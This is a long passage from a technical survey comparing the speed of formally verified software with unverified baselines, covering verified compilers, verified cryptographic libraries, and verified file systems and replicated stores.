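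Since then, other companies have used CompCert in certified products. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes MTU Friedrichshafen, which qualified CompCert for a nuclear-energy project in 2017. MTU reported about 28% less processor load than with its conventional compiler. MTU does not name that compiler or its settings in the quotation, so the figure cannot be compared with Airbus's.

### Random testing

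CompCert's proof reduces miscompilations, and researchers have tested this directly with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake. In the original 2011 study, which CompCert's manual quotes, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers and found that every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced wrong code.

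*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) reports that testers found five defects in CompCert, all in its unverified front end. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, with 2.1 set to inline heavily. He found no miscompilations by CompCert. For comparison, he ran GCC and Clang with optimization off and found one miscompilation by GCC in the first million programs and none in the second. Unoptimized GCC and Clang were therefore almost as reliable as CompCert in this test, but they produce slower code. Regehr expected them to miscompile a few programs per million with optimization on.

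The errors found in CompCert tend to be in places the theorem does not cover. Leroy told Regehr that after the developers added 64-bit integers, Csmith found several cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows this, since it applies only when compilation succeeds. Monniaux and Six mention that the unverified code that prints assembly language wrote a rarely used instruction incorrectly. They also mention two instructions whose formal descriptions were wrong, so the proof relied on false assumptions about them.

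For most software, a few miscompilations per million random programs hardly matter. According to CompCert's manual, compiler bugs are negligible in everyday programs compared with the bugs already in the source code. Developers of such software who switch from GCC -O2 to CompCert therefore give up 10 to 20% of speed, or more in numerical code, to remove a small risk. The proof is much more valuable to developers who would otherwise have to inspect the compiled code by hand.

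### CakeML and Pancake

CakeML is a verified compiler for a functional programming language of the same name, which includes much of Standard ML. Its guarantee extends to the compiler's own machine code, unlike CompCert's. CompCert's developers wrote most of it in Rocq's own language, and an unverified OCaml compiler turns the result into an executable program. CakeML's developers had their compiler compile itself inside the proof assistant HOL4, which produced a proof about the resulting machine code. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan et al., 2019) reports that this takes about 9 hours of translation and another 24 to 30 hours of computation.

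They compared CakeML with four unverified compilers for Standard ML: MLton, Poly/ML, SML/NJ and Moscow ML. (OCaml, a related language, was not part of the comparison.) They ran 16 benchmark programs 20 times each on a laptop with a 2.7 GHz Intel i7 processor. The paper plots the results without giving an average, but the pattern depends strongly on the type of program:

| Type of program | Result for CakeML | Reason |
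|---|---|---|
| Small, purely functional | Close to the others, and fastest on two Fibonacci programs with unbounded integers | The numbers fit into one machine word, which CakeML handles efficiently |
| Large, purely functional | Weaker | CakeML's optimizations do little for functions that take several arguments as one group |
| Programs that modify arrays | Weaker | CakeML checks every array access while the program runs |
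| Calculations with very large integers | Far slower than MLton | MLton uses GMP, a highly tuned arithmetic library |

The Fibonacci result depends on the baseline, because CakeML's integers have no size limit and the researchers could configure only MLton and Poly/ML to work the same way. The comparison also left out benchmarks that needed features CakeML lacked, such as records. CakeML's automatic memory management took little time when the programs had a gigabyte of memory, but with 10 megabytes, three programs ran out of memory. CakeML's theorem permits this because the definition of its source language does not include memory limits.

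Automatic memory management also makes CakeML unsuitable for device drivers, since it can pause a program at any moment. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, January 2025) presented a simpler language for them. Pancake has no types, treats all basic data as machine words and fixes memory use in advance. Its compiler reuses the later passes of CakeML and their proofs. It also calculates how much stack memory a program can need, with a proof that this amount is enough, provided that functions call themselves only as their last step.

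The researchers rewrote the Ethernet driver of LionsOS, the seL4-based system from the previous section, in Pancake and verified it. They report that the driver performs "very close to the C version". A team member with no previous verification experience did the work in about three months.

CakeML was designed for programs that start once, run and exit, but LionsOS calls a driver's functions repeatedly. Running the start-up code for each call was slow, so the developers changed the compiler to let other programs call these functions directly. The compiler's main theorem did not yet cover such calls when the paper appeared. The preemption points in seL4 were also ready before their proof.

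### Compiling seL4

seL4's developers first tried to solve their compiler problem with CompCert. Matt, a developer who wrote on the project's mailing list in early 2015, recalled that the necessary changes to the kernel were mostly cosmetic. But GCC's code "significantly outperformed" CompCert's, although each new CompCert release was narrowing the gap. Monniaux and Six likewise say that the result was too slow, and a reply in the forum thread *Compiling seL4 with CompCert* mentions "performance degradation". None of them gives a figure.

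Besides speed, another problem with compiling seL4 with CompCert was that their proofs use different formal descriptions of C, one written in Isabelle and the other in Rocq. An operating-system kernel sometimes breaks the rules of C on purpose, and the two descriptions might differ on what happens then. If they do, the compiled kernel could be wrong even though both proofs are correct.

The seL4 team chose translation validation instead, which checks the output of an ordinary compiler. Sewell and colleagues built a tool that translates both the C code and GCC's machine code into the same simple language and compares them function by function. For code without loops, it uses automatic solvers to check whether any input could make the two versions give different results. For a loop, it searches for a point in each version that the two reach in step, and proves by induction that their variables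 correspond at every visit. The compiler can contain bugs, as long as they do not affect this program.

Sewell (2017), in *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems*, later improved the tool. The two sets of results are:

| | 2013, -O1 | 2013, -O2 | 2017, -O1 | 2017, -O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions proved | 234 | 145 | 268 | 255 |
| Proofs failed | 0 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
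| Functions left out | 26 | 62 | 16 | 16 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4.4 hours | 45 hours | 106 hours |

The functions left out mainly control the hardware directly, which the proof of the C code does not cover either. The times are not directly comparable, because Sewell used a different computer and a newer kernel, and checked more difficult functions. A few functions take most of the checking time. In the 2017 run at -O1, the fastest 90% of functions took less than three hours in total.

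Translation validation did not keep all of GCC's speed. The kernel's usual high-performance setting is -O2, and Sewell and colleagues found that the kernel runs 15 to 20% slower at -O1, depending on the system call. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes an extension of the tool to 64-bit RISC-V processors, but still lists complete coverage on 32-bit Arm only for -O1. The slowdown at -O1 is about as large as CompCert's average gap to GCC -O2, though the programs measured are very different. The causes also overlap, since most of the failed proofs in 2013 involved loop optimizations, including loop-invariant code motion.

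The tool also required changes to seL4. The developers enlarged some small data fields to 32 bits and added notes that stop GCC from merging certain functions, which made the kernel 169 instructions longer in one case. Sewell took seven weeks to prove a new rule about arrays. Monniaux and Six pointed out in 2021 that nobody had applied the method to any program except seL4, and suspected that each new program would need considerable work.

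A new compiler version can also require more work, and the team had to adjust the tool several times when changing versions of GCC. The 2013 proofs cover code compiled with GCC 4.5.1, but seL4's performance page lists GCC 14.2.0 for a 32-bit Arm build, so the fast message times in the previous section were not measured on the binaries in these experiments.

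## Verified cryptographic code

Cryptographic routines are among the easiest programs to verify. Most are short, and many contain no branches, so a proof has few cases to consider. Their specifications are also exact. For example, s2n-bignum, a library of verified large-number arithmetic from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers a and b. According to Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster*, the routine's specification requires the output memory to hold a × b afterwards and lists everything else the routine may change. That list rules out faults like the one in Kosmatov and colleagues' maximum function, which overwrote its inputs.

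Whole algorithms need longer specifications, but people can still review them. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) specifies ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, in 308 lines, and verifies a Rust program of 2,349 lines against that specification. Heavy reuse spreads the work of a proof over a huge number of runs. According to *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues), all major web browsers and mobile platforms use code from a single verified generator, Fiat Cryptography.

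### Constant-time code

Constant-time code executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret values are. It can still take longer for a longer message, since the length is usually public. An ordinary comparison of two strings stops at the first difference, so an attacker who times it can guess a secret one byte at a time. A constant-time comparison checks every byte, collects the differences in one number and tests at the end whether that number is zero. Constant-time code also avoids instructions like division, whose duration may depend on the numbers involved.

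These techniques are easy to get wrong. Ho and colleagues found a bug in a comparison function for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. The function collected the differences between two arrays in a 16-bit number but then shifted the result by 8 bits instead of 16, so it reported the arrays as equal if their differences set all 16 bits. The proof failed until the researchers corrected the shift.

### Verified C and verified assembly

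The developers of HACL*, a library used in Firefox and Linux, write its algorithms in a subset of F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A tool translates the verified program into C. In 2017, they reported that the fastest assembly was 1.1 to 5.7 times as fast as their C code, depending on the algorithm. "Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F*" (2017) reports a gap of 3 to 4 times for several primitives and attributes it to hand optimization and vector instructions, which process several numbers at once.

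Most of this gap comes from using C. According to *The Last Mile* (2019), HACL*'s code can be as fast as the fastest unverified C if an ordinary, unverified compiler translates it. To match the speed of assembly, the developers had to verify assembly too, which they wrote in the Vale language. EverCrypt, a related library, combines verified C and assembly. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (2021) says such libraries match the speed of hand-tuned OpenSSL, a widely used unverified library. In *Verified Transformations* (2021), Bosamiya, Gibson and colleagues made assembly easier to verify by proving that certain rearrangements preserve its behaviour. The rearranged code was also faster on some processors.

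Some verified code is still slower than unverified code. In Ho and colleagues' measurements, HACL*'s FrodoKEM code was about 12 times slower than the unverified reference version. However, HACL* was 20 to 40% faster than Microsoft's unverified C library SymCrypt at AES-GCM encryption, for which Vale code exists.

### Generated code and random search

Fiat Cryptography generates code for elliptic-curve arithmetic, which many key-exchange and signature methods use. Given a large prime such as 2²⁵⁵ − 19, it produces code for arithmetic modulo that prime, with a correctness proof in Rocq. Ordinary compilers then translate the code but optimize it poorly, because much of their optimization concerns branches and loops, which this code lacks.

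CryptOpt replaces the compiler with random search. It starts with any correct assembly program, then changes one instruction or the order of two operations and times the result on the actual processor. It keeps the new version if it is faster and otherwise goes back to the old one. When the search time runs out, a checker verified in Rocq confirms that the final program does the same thing as the original, which is a form of translation validation.

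Kuepper and colleagues tested their compiler with nine primes on eight Intel and AMD processors. Its code was on average 1.42 times as fast as code from GCC 11.3 and 1.19 times as fast as code from Clang 14. Clang's code was therefore about 19% faster than GCC's, so switching from GCC to Clang would have brought about half of the gain. All three programs came from the same verified source, so the comparison measures differences between the compilers, not the slowdown from verification.

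The researchers compared CryptOpt's code with the hand-written assembly in libsecp256k1, the library behind Bitcoin's signatures. CryptOpt's code was 5% faster, but that version had no proof because the checker did not yet support everything in the test.

### Proofs about finished assembly

AWS's engineers write the s2n-bignum library in assembly and verify the machine code in HOL Light. Their proofs start from a description of what each processor instruction does. HOL Light then runs the routine on symbols such as a and b instead of numbers, which gives the final state of the machine as a formula in those symbols. The engineer has to prove that this formula equals, for example, a × b. No compiler is involved, but the work is slow, and AWS reported one person-year for the key-exchange algorithm X25519.

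Daniel J. Bernstein, who helped design X25519, compared three implementations of it in the talk *Fast, constant-time, correct* (October 2025). On an Intel Skylake core, generating a key and completing an exchange took 114,000 cycles with s2n-bignum, which contains verified code; 248,000 with OpenSSL; and 332,000 with libcrux, a partly verified Rust library.

Part of s2n-bignum's speed comes from tailoring code to each chip, which adds proof work. Slides by AWS (2024) report that the version for Amazon's Graviton 3 processor runs 51% slower on a Graviton 2 than that chip's own version, and that the Graviton 2 version runs 39% slower on a Graviton 3 than the version made for it. The library supports only 64-bit Arm, Intel and AMD processors.

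Jasmin is a language that gives programmers control over instructions without making them write plain assembly. It has loops and procedures, and its compiler is verified in Rocq. Programmers can use EasyCrypt to prove that a Jasmin program is correct and resists timing attacks. The Formosa project uses both Jasmin and EasyCrypt.

SymCrypt is part of Windows. Ho and colleagues automatically translated its Rust code into Lean and proved that the translated code meets the standards, with AI agents writing most of the proofs. They also wrote some new Rust code. The table shows results for several libraries on an Intel Xeon W-2155.

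| Operation | Unverified baseline | Verified code | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 hashing | SymCrypt C | SymCrypt Rust | 8% faster |
| SHA-256 hashing | SymCrypt C, with vector instructions | SymCrypt Rust | About 40% slower |
| AES-GCM encryption | SymCrypt C | SymCrypt Rust | About 11% slower |
| AES-GCM encryption | SymCrypt C | libcrux | 6 to 12 times slower |
| ML-KEM, using a key | SymCrypt C | SymCrypt Rust | 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast |
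| ML-KEM, using a key | SymCrypt C | Formosa | 2 to 3 times as fast |
| FrodoKEM | Reference C | SymCrypt Rust | Within 10% |

The verified libraries differ more in speed from one another than most of them do from the baseline. The researchers attribute these differences to vector instructions and the order of operations. For example, libcrux is slow at AES-GCM because it interleaves two parts of the calculation badly.

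Some projects verify existing code without changing it, so its speed stays the same. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* did this for AES-GCM and SHA-384 code in AWS's library. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system did the same for a popular Rust library.

### How a proof can make code faster

ML-KEM calculates modulo q = 3,329, which means only the remainder after division by q matters. Reducing every intermediate result to this remainder is too slow, so fast programs store numbers in signed 16-bit integers, which can hold values up to 32,767, and reduce them only when they might overflow. A fully reduced number is at most 3,328, so nine can be added without overflow because their sum is at most 29,952, but the sum of ten can reach 33,280.

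If an engineer adds ten numbers before reducing the sum, the result can overflow. With random numbers, the average sum is only 16,640 and an overflow happens about twice in 10¹⁵ trials, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the mistake. Without a reliable way to calculate worst cases across the whole program, a careful engineer will reduce more often than necessary, and every extra reduction takes time.

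Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* describes how a verifier can track the largest possible value through every function. The verifier accepts nine additions and rejects ten, so the engineer can safely remove any reduction that the proof does not need. Ho and colleagues also deleted reductions from SymCrypt, as well as loops that turned out never to need a second iteration, but they do not report how much time this saved.

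Proofs also help people adopt algorithms they would otherwise consider too risky. X25519 has to invert a number modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. In 2020, the cryptographer Thomas Pornin published a method that took about 6,000 cycles on Skylake, but an earlier version of the paper had a gap in its proof, and the algorithm failed on one example. Bernstein asked an audience whether they would deploy the corrected version. AWS adopted a similar algorithm with a machine-checked proof in 2021, and later one that takes 4,000 cycles and whose mathematics is even harder to check by hand. The second change saved 2,000 cycles, about 2% of a key exchange.

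Without such proofs, choosing slower code out of caution can still leave a vulnerability. Cloudflare said in 2023 that it had chosen a version of Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, without fast vector instructions because it was "more worried about implementation mistakes". Researchers then found that most Kyber implementations divided secret numbers, which allowed a timing attack called KyberSlash. The vector version was immune because it did not use division.

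### AWS's production results

AWS has put several of these routines into AWS-LC, the cryptographic library behind its cloud services. The elliptic-curve results appear in Amazon Science's *Better-performing “25519” elliptic-curve cryptography*, and the ML-KEM results appear in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* by Kostic, Becker and colleagues.

| Operation | Processor | Previous code in AWS-LC | Throughput afterwards |
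|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signing, 2,048 / 3,072 / 4,096 bits | Graviton 2 | Less optimized | +81% / +33% / +94% |
| X25519 key exchange | Average of Graviton 2, Graviton 3 and Intel Ice Lake | Existing implementation | +113% |
| Ed25519 signing / verification | Same average | Existing implementation | +108% / +37% |
| AES-XTS disk encryption, 512 bytes | Graviton family | Optimized assembly | About the same or slightly higher |
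| ML-KEM | Graviton | Plain reference C | 2.08 to 2.78 times |
| ML-KEM | x86 | Plain reference C | 1.5 to 2.0 times |

The RSA gain came from ordinary optimization. A method that replaces some multiplications with additions made signing 31 to 49% faster for the 2,048- and 4,096-bit keys. Vector instructions and a faster table lookup accounted for the rest. AWS also had a faster version that used an instruction order found by SLOTHY, a program that searches for the best order. That version improved on the original by 95 to 120% for the same two key sizes and by 46% for 3,072 bits, but AWS held it back because the new order was difficult to verify. It would have been about 8 to 13% faster than the code AWS released, so in this case requiring a proof made the product slower than it could have been.

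AWS later wrote proofs for ML-KEM that do not depend on the order of instructions, so engineers can now rerun SLOTHY for a new chip without changing the proof.

ML-KEM's large gain is mostly due to its baseline, reference code written for clarity. At the middle security level, Amazon Science measured 2.0 to 2.1 times the reference code's throughput on an Intel Xeon 8488C and 2.3 to 2.7 times on a Graviton 3. (The article gives 2.3 for decapsulation on the Graviton, but its throughput figures, 23,919 and 64,765 operations per second, work out to 2.7.) Good unverified assembly would probably have brought a similar improvement. The elliptic-curve baseline is less clear. AWS-LC started from Google's BoringSSL, which uses Fiat Cryptography, so some of the old code may already have been verified.

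AES-XTS is the best test of how verification alone affects speed, because the previous code was already optimized assembly. According to AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS*, the engineers simplified a complicated loop so that SLOTHY could optimize it and they could prove it correct. The new code lost some speed because it no longer interleaved certain instructions, but keeping all keys in registers made it about as fast as before.

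In *An unexpected discovery*, AWS reports more generally that its verified code often runs faster than the unverified code it replaces. It attributes this to bug fixes made during verification and to engineers' greater confidence in trying further optimizations. The results above suggest that the proof itself adds little speed. But if a company would never deploy aggressively optimized assembly without a proof, its alternative is the slow version, as it was for Airbus, so the whole gain depends on verification.

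### Timeline of ML-KEM

Verified code for ML-KEM appeared before the US standards institute NIST published the final standard in August 2024. By January 2024, the company Cryspen had a new implementation in libcrux, which its developers discussed on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. AWS and others started mlkem-native, the project behind the figures above, also in 2024. AWS-LC-FIPS 3.1, a release for users who need government-approved cryptography, still contained the reference C code, which version 4.0 replaced with mlkem-native. Ho and colleagues' verification of SymCrypt's version followed in September 2026.

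These projects use "verified" for different amounts of proof. Slides by AWS (2026) list 191 proofs for mlkem-native's C code and 36 for its assembly. The assembly proofs show that the code computes correct results, but the C proofs only rule out memory errors and arithmetic overflow. Ho and colleagues proved that their code for the whole algorithm computes correct results, but not that the compiled program runs in constant time.

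### Defects in libraries advertised as verified

In a talk, Bernstein criticized libcrux, whose website advertised "the highest level of assurance" that the library was free of bugs. One of its functions, which OpenSSH also uses, checks whether a secret byte is zero without branching. A compiler may recognize the pattern and insert a branch, which would reveal the secret through timing. Bernstein did not show that a compiler had done this to libcrux, but compilers had inserted branches into similar code, and in 2024 a researcher used such a branch to extract keys from the Kyber reference software.

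Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, acknowledges in the slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that libcrux's checks prevent timing leaks in the Rust source but not leaks introduced by a compiler. According to the same slides, verifying this code uncovered KyberSlash. Proofs about machine code avoid the compiler problem. By October 2025, AWS had proved that all the s2n-bignum assembly then identified for use in AWS-LC was constant-time, provided the processor's instructions have the timing behaviour assumed in the proofs.

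*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen defects in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt real messages. The other four were in specifications or proofs, such as a wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification. Such a mistake means the proof no longer shows that the program's output is correct, though the output may still be correct.

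Bhargavan (2026) replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* on 12 February, after Kobeissi had published the first five defects. The reply acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, including one that Bhargavan had introduced, but maintained that nobody had found any in the verified code. Kobeissi's later findings about specifications weaken that defence. Bhargavan also reported that over nine years, HACL*'s developers twice had to correct a specification, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C support code, which makes up about 1,800 of the library's 135,000 lines.

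The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, complained in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Bhargavan later conceded to The Register, as quoted by the blog flyingpenguin, that "we did not do great with these advisories". By April, Symbolic Software had counted sixteen defects across six projects in *The Verification Facade* (2026) and had begun to criticize the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for verification.

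Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified library, but judged that AWS documents the limits of its proofs more systematically. Clear documentation matters because users can check a theorem's statement without reading its proof. Bernstein checked the statement for s2n-bignum's X25519 routine, which has 18 lines plus thousands of lines of shared definitions describing the processor. He found this much less work than checking an implementation by hand.

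## Verified file systems and distributed systems

A file system has to survive a power failure in the middle of its work, and a database that runs on several machines has to keep giving correct answers when one of them crashes or the network loses a message. Proofs about such systems must cover every point at which a failure could happen. They must also cover every order in which threads could act, unless the system runs only one operation at a time, which makes it easier to verify but slower.

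### Crashes, threads and replicas

Creating a file changes at least two disk blocks. One belongs to the directory, which gains an entry for the new file, and the other holds the inode, a record of where the file's contents are. If the computer crashes between the two writes, the directory may list a file that does not exist. Many file systems prevent this with a write-ahead log. They first copy all the changes to a reserved part of the disk, then write a commit record to mark the copy as complete, and only then change the real blocks. After a crash, a recovery program applies the logged changes if it finds the commit record, and otherwise ignores them.

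A proof of crash safety shows that recovery always leaves the disk in a state that the specification allows. FSCQ, which MIT researchers presented in 2015, was the first file system with a machine-checked proof of this kind. Its specification requires every system call to take effect either completely or not at all, and to write its effect to disk before returning.

A crash can leave a disk in many different states because the disk keeps recent writes in a buffer and may save them in any order. If ten writes to different blocks are in the buffer when the power fails, any of 1,024 combinations may have been saved. FSCQ's developers ran a short script that created, moved and deleted a few files, and found 320 different states in which a crash could leave the disk. Recovery turned these into 10 states that a user could tell apart, all acceptable. A file system can reduce the number of possible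 states by waiting for the disk to empty its buffer, but each wait took about 2.8 milliseconds on the solid-state disk (SSD) in FSCQ's tests.

Concurrent threads further multiply the number of cases. In GoJournal, a later verified system, one optimization replaced an old write still in memory with a newer one to the same block. If another thread was already copying the old write to disk, the result was unpredictable. Unit tests missed this mistake, and the developers found it only when they tried to prove the code correct.

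The usual goal for a service that runs on several machines is linearizability, which means that clients get the same answers as they would from a single machine handling one request at a time. The replicas, which hold copies of the data, agree on the order of requests through a protocol such as Paxos or Raft. A system that never replies is also linearizable, so it takes extra work to prove liveness, which means that requests eventually get an answer.

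### FSCQ and DFSCQ

FSCQ's developers compared it with two unverified file systems on a mail server that saved every change to disk immediately. Delivering a message took 118 milliseconds with FSCQ, 103 with xv6 (a simple teaching system with a similar design) and 64 with ext4 (a standard Linux file system). FSCQ therefore had 54% of ext4's throughput and 87% of xv6's.

The number of waits explains most of these times. Each message required ten transactions. FSCQ and xv6 wait four times per transaction: after filling the log, after writing the commit record, after changing the real blocks and after clearing the log. ext4 waits only twice, because it leaves changes in the log until the log is full. At 2.8 milliseconds per wait, this comes to 112 milliseconds for FSCQ and xv6 and 56 for ext4. Most of FSCQ's gap to ext4 therefore comes from its simple design, which xv6, an unverified system,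 shares. The smaller gap to xv6 arises because FSCQ's Haskell code, generated from a Rocq program, used about four times as much processor time as xv6's C code.

The comparison also favours FSCQ, since ext4 does not normally save every change immediately. ext4 was much faster in its default mode, but FSCQ's specification rules that mode out. Yxv6, a later system from the University of Washington, came within a factor of ten of the speed of ext4's default configuration. Yxv6 also had a faster mode that delayed writes, but Chen, Chajed and colleagues (2017) point out in *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification* that nobody had specified what should survive a crash in that mode, so it had no meaningful proof of crash safety.

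Chen and colleagues wrote such a specification for their own file system, DFSCQ. Changes may stay in memory until a program calls fsync, a standard request to save them. If the computer crashes before then, changes to names and directories made up to some point survive and later ones are lost, while changes to file contents may survive in any order. This weaker guarantee lets DFSCQ save many changes together. It can also write new contents over old ones without first copying them to the log. On a fast SSD, skipping the log in this way raised ext4's speed on large writes from 152 to 294 megabytes per second.

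The shortcut proved risky in ext4, whose developers had combined it with checksums, which allow the file system to skip one of its waits. After a crash, a new file could then contain data that another user had deleted. The developers took six years to discover this, and in 2014 they fixed it by forbidding the combination. DFSCQ uses both optimizations together, with a proof that this is safe.

DFSCQ was still much slower than ext4 on the fast SSD. Chen and colleagues report that it reached 103 megabytes per second on large writes, 35% of ext4's 295, and 1,618 files per second on small files, 33% of ext4's 4,977. Elsewhere, their paper gives ext4's small-file rate as 4,560 per second, which would make DFSCQ's rate 35% of ext4's. They attribute the gap to Haskell.

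The gap almost disappeared on slower disks. Creating a small file on the fast SSD took DFSCQ about 0.6 milliseconds and ext4 about 0.2. On a cheap SSD, ext4 needed 6.8 milliseconds per file, so the same extra 0.4 milliseconds of processor time would add only about 6%. DFSCQ was slightly faster than ext4 there because it wrote one block fewer per file. The overhead of the Haskell code matters more as disks get faster.

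DFSCQ also handles only one system call at a time. The benchmarks above provide little evidence of how much this matters on a busy server with many processor cores.

### GoJournal and DaisyNFS

The next generation of systems from MIT removed both limits. GoJournal (2021) is a verified write-ahead log that several threads can use at once, and it is written in Go, which compiles to fairly fast machine code. To test it, the developers built GoNFS, a server for NFS, a protocol for using files on another machine. They compared GoNFS with Linux's NFS server running on ext4. GoNFS matched or exceeded Linux's throughput when the files were in memory, and reached at least 90% of it on a fast SSD.

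On a slower SSD, GoNFS fell below 20% of Linux's throughput when writing a large file. NFS lets a client mark writes as "unstable", so the server may save them later. Most of the proof already supported such writes, but GoJournal's top-level specification did not cover them, so the developers had GoNFS save each 64-kilobyte batch immediately. Each wait for this disk to save data took about 2 milliseconds, so even one wait per batch limited throughput to 32 megabytes per second. With unstable writes enabled, GoNFS reached 90% of Linux's throughput.

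GoNFS's good results come from a system in which only the log is verified. The server on top of the log is about 3,900 lines of unverified Go. The developers also verified a simpler 462-line server, but the benchmarks used the full one.

DaisyNFS (2022) has a proof for the file system as well. Each file operation runs as a transaction, which locks every object it uses and holds the locks until its changes are committed. The developers proved once that such transactions behave as if they ran one after another, so they could verify the file operations in Dafny as if there were only one thread. About 1,100 lines of code, mainly for the network protocol, remain unverified.

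To make the compiled code fast, the developers avoided Dafny's built-in lists, which copy data too often when compiled to Go. They instead changed raw bytes in place through a small interface that they tested but did not verify. They also replaced Dafny's unlimited integers with 64-bit ones and proved that these never overflow. This is the same choice as in the absolute-value example in the first section, and here the extra proof work made the program significantly faster.

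Tej Chajed's thesis, *Verifying a concurrent, crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning* (2022), reports that DaisyNFS, a verified file system, achieves at least 60% of the Linux NFS server's throughput on the most challenging concurrent benchmarks and 90% on other workloads. The lower figure comes from a test that repeatedly creates, saves and deletes small files. DaisyNFS sends more requests to the disk than Linux and does not write blocks in sequence. With an in-memory disk, the two performed about equally.

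With separate locks, the file system's throughput rose as clients were added, though less than Linux's did, partly because GoJournal still uses one lock when it installs committed changes. When the developers replaced the separate locks with one lock for the whole file system, throughput with a single client rose slightly, but adding clients no longer increased it.

The DaisyNFS developers set ext4 to write all data through its log, as DaisyNFS does. Ext4 was 60% faster on large files in its default mode, so DaisyNFS would reach about 60% of ext4's throughput on those files (1/1.6) instead of matching it. Logging all data is a fair baseline for users who need every write to be safe when the server replies. Other users can choose the faster default mode and accept that a crash may lose recent data.

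*SquirrelFS* (2024) describes a file system for persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power. It relies on the Rust compiler, rather than a full proof, to check crash consistency. On workloads of almost entirely small reads, where all the file systems tested performed alike, its performance was within 10% of that of ext4's version for persistent memory. On workloads with 50% updates, it was the fastest of those tested. These results show that crash-safety checks need not slow a program down, but the compiler checks much less than the proofs of DFSCQ or DaisyNFS establish.

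### Replicated services and key-value stores

IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project from 2015, produced two verified systems in Dafny. IronRSL uses Paxos to keep a service running on several machines, and IronKV is a key-value store, a simple database that looks up values by key. Unlike most similar projects, IronFleet also proved liveness.

The researchers tested IronRSL with three replicas that maintained a counter. Its peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of that of an unverified Paxos program written in Go. IronKV reached 25 to 75% of the throughput of Redis, a popular unverified store written in C, depending on the size of the values and whether clients read or wrote them. The processor limited throughput in all tests.

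The researchers attribute part of this gap to verification. Programs run faster if they change data in place, but such changes complicate the proof, and measurements showed that avoiding them was a significant bottleneck. Each optimization also needed its own proof, so the team had time for fewer of them. Batching, which handles several requests together, took two to three person-months and made IronRSL significantly faster. Another part of the gap arose because Dafny compiled the programs to C#, which adds runtime checks for errors that the proof had already ruled out.

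Developers using Verdi, a framework from the University of Washington, instead verify a program for an ideal network, and a verified transformation adds the protection it needs on a real one. In *Planning for change in a formal verification of the Raft consensus protocol*, Woos, Wilcox and colleagues (2016) used Verdi to give the first formal proof that Raft's replicas never disagree about the order of requests, and connected the proof to a working program.

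Verdi's developers reported performance similar to that of unverified systems. However, their comparison with etcd, a widely used store based on Raft, apparently used only about 100 requests over around three seconds. A test that small can rule out a large slowdown but can't measure throughput under load. IronRSL handled thousands of requests per second under load.

Grove, a verification library presented in 2023, supports features that IronFleet lacked, including recovery after a crash and several threads per machine. Sharma, Jung and colleagues used it to verify vKV, a replicated key-value store in Go. On a single core, vKV reached 67 to 73% of Redis's throughput. Going from one server to three roughly doubled its throughput, because any replica can answer a read. Leases, which are promises that expire after a set time, make this safe. While a replica holds a lease, the other machines cannot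 replace it. Proofs about leases have to include clocks, which earlier verified systems avoided.

### Has the gap closed?

| Year | System | Language it runs in | Baseline | Workload | Throughput relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FSCQ | Haskell | ext4, saving every change | Mail server, SSD | 54% |
| 2015 | IronRSL | C# | Paxos in Go | Replicated counter | At least 42% |
| 2015 | IronKV | C# | Redis | Reads and writes | 25–75% |
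| 2017 | DFSCQ | Haskell | ext4, default log mode | Small files / large writes, fast SSD | 33% / 35% |
| 2021 | GoNFS (only the log verified) | Go | Linux NFS, all data logged | Small files and software build, fast SSD | At least 90% |
| 2022 | DaisyNFS | Go | Linux NFS, all data logged | Small files / other workloads, fast SSD | 60% / 90% |
| 2023 | vKV | Go | Redis | Single core | 67–73% |
| 2024 | SquirrelFS (compiler checks only) | Rust | ext4 for persistent memory | Mostly reads | Within 10% |

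The gap has narrowed, but less than the table suggests, partly because the later comparison used a slower baseline. For small files on a fast SSD, throughput relative to the baseline rose from 33% for DFSCQ to 60% for DaisyNFS. Chen and colleagues also measured ext4 with all data going through the log, and it created 3,720 files per second. DFSCQ reaches 43% of that speed. For large writes, switching to this baseline raises DFSCQ from 35% to 68%, compared with about 100% for DaisyNFS. NFS also adds the same protocol work to both sides of the later comparison, which brings any ratio closer to 100%.

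Replacing Haskell with Go and allowing concurrent operations probably account for most of the remaining improvement. Switching to Go was a change of tools, but concurrency required new proof methods because nobody had verified a concurrent, crash-safe log before GoJournal. More recent storage projects, including PoWER (2025), use Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Rust does not need automatic memory management, so using it could remove more of the language's overhead.

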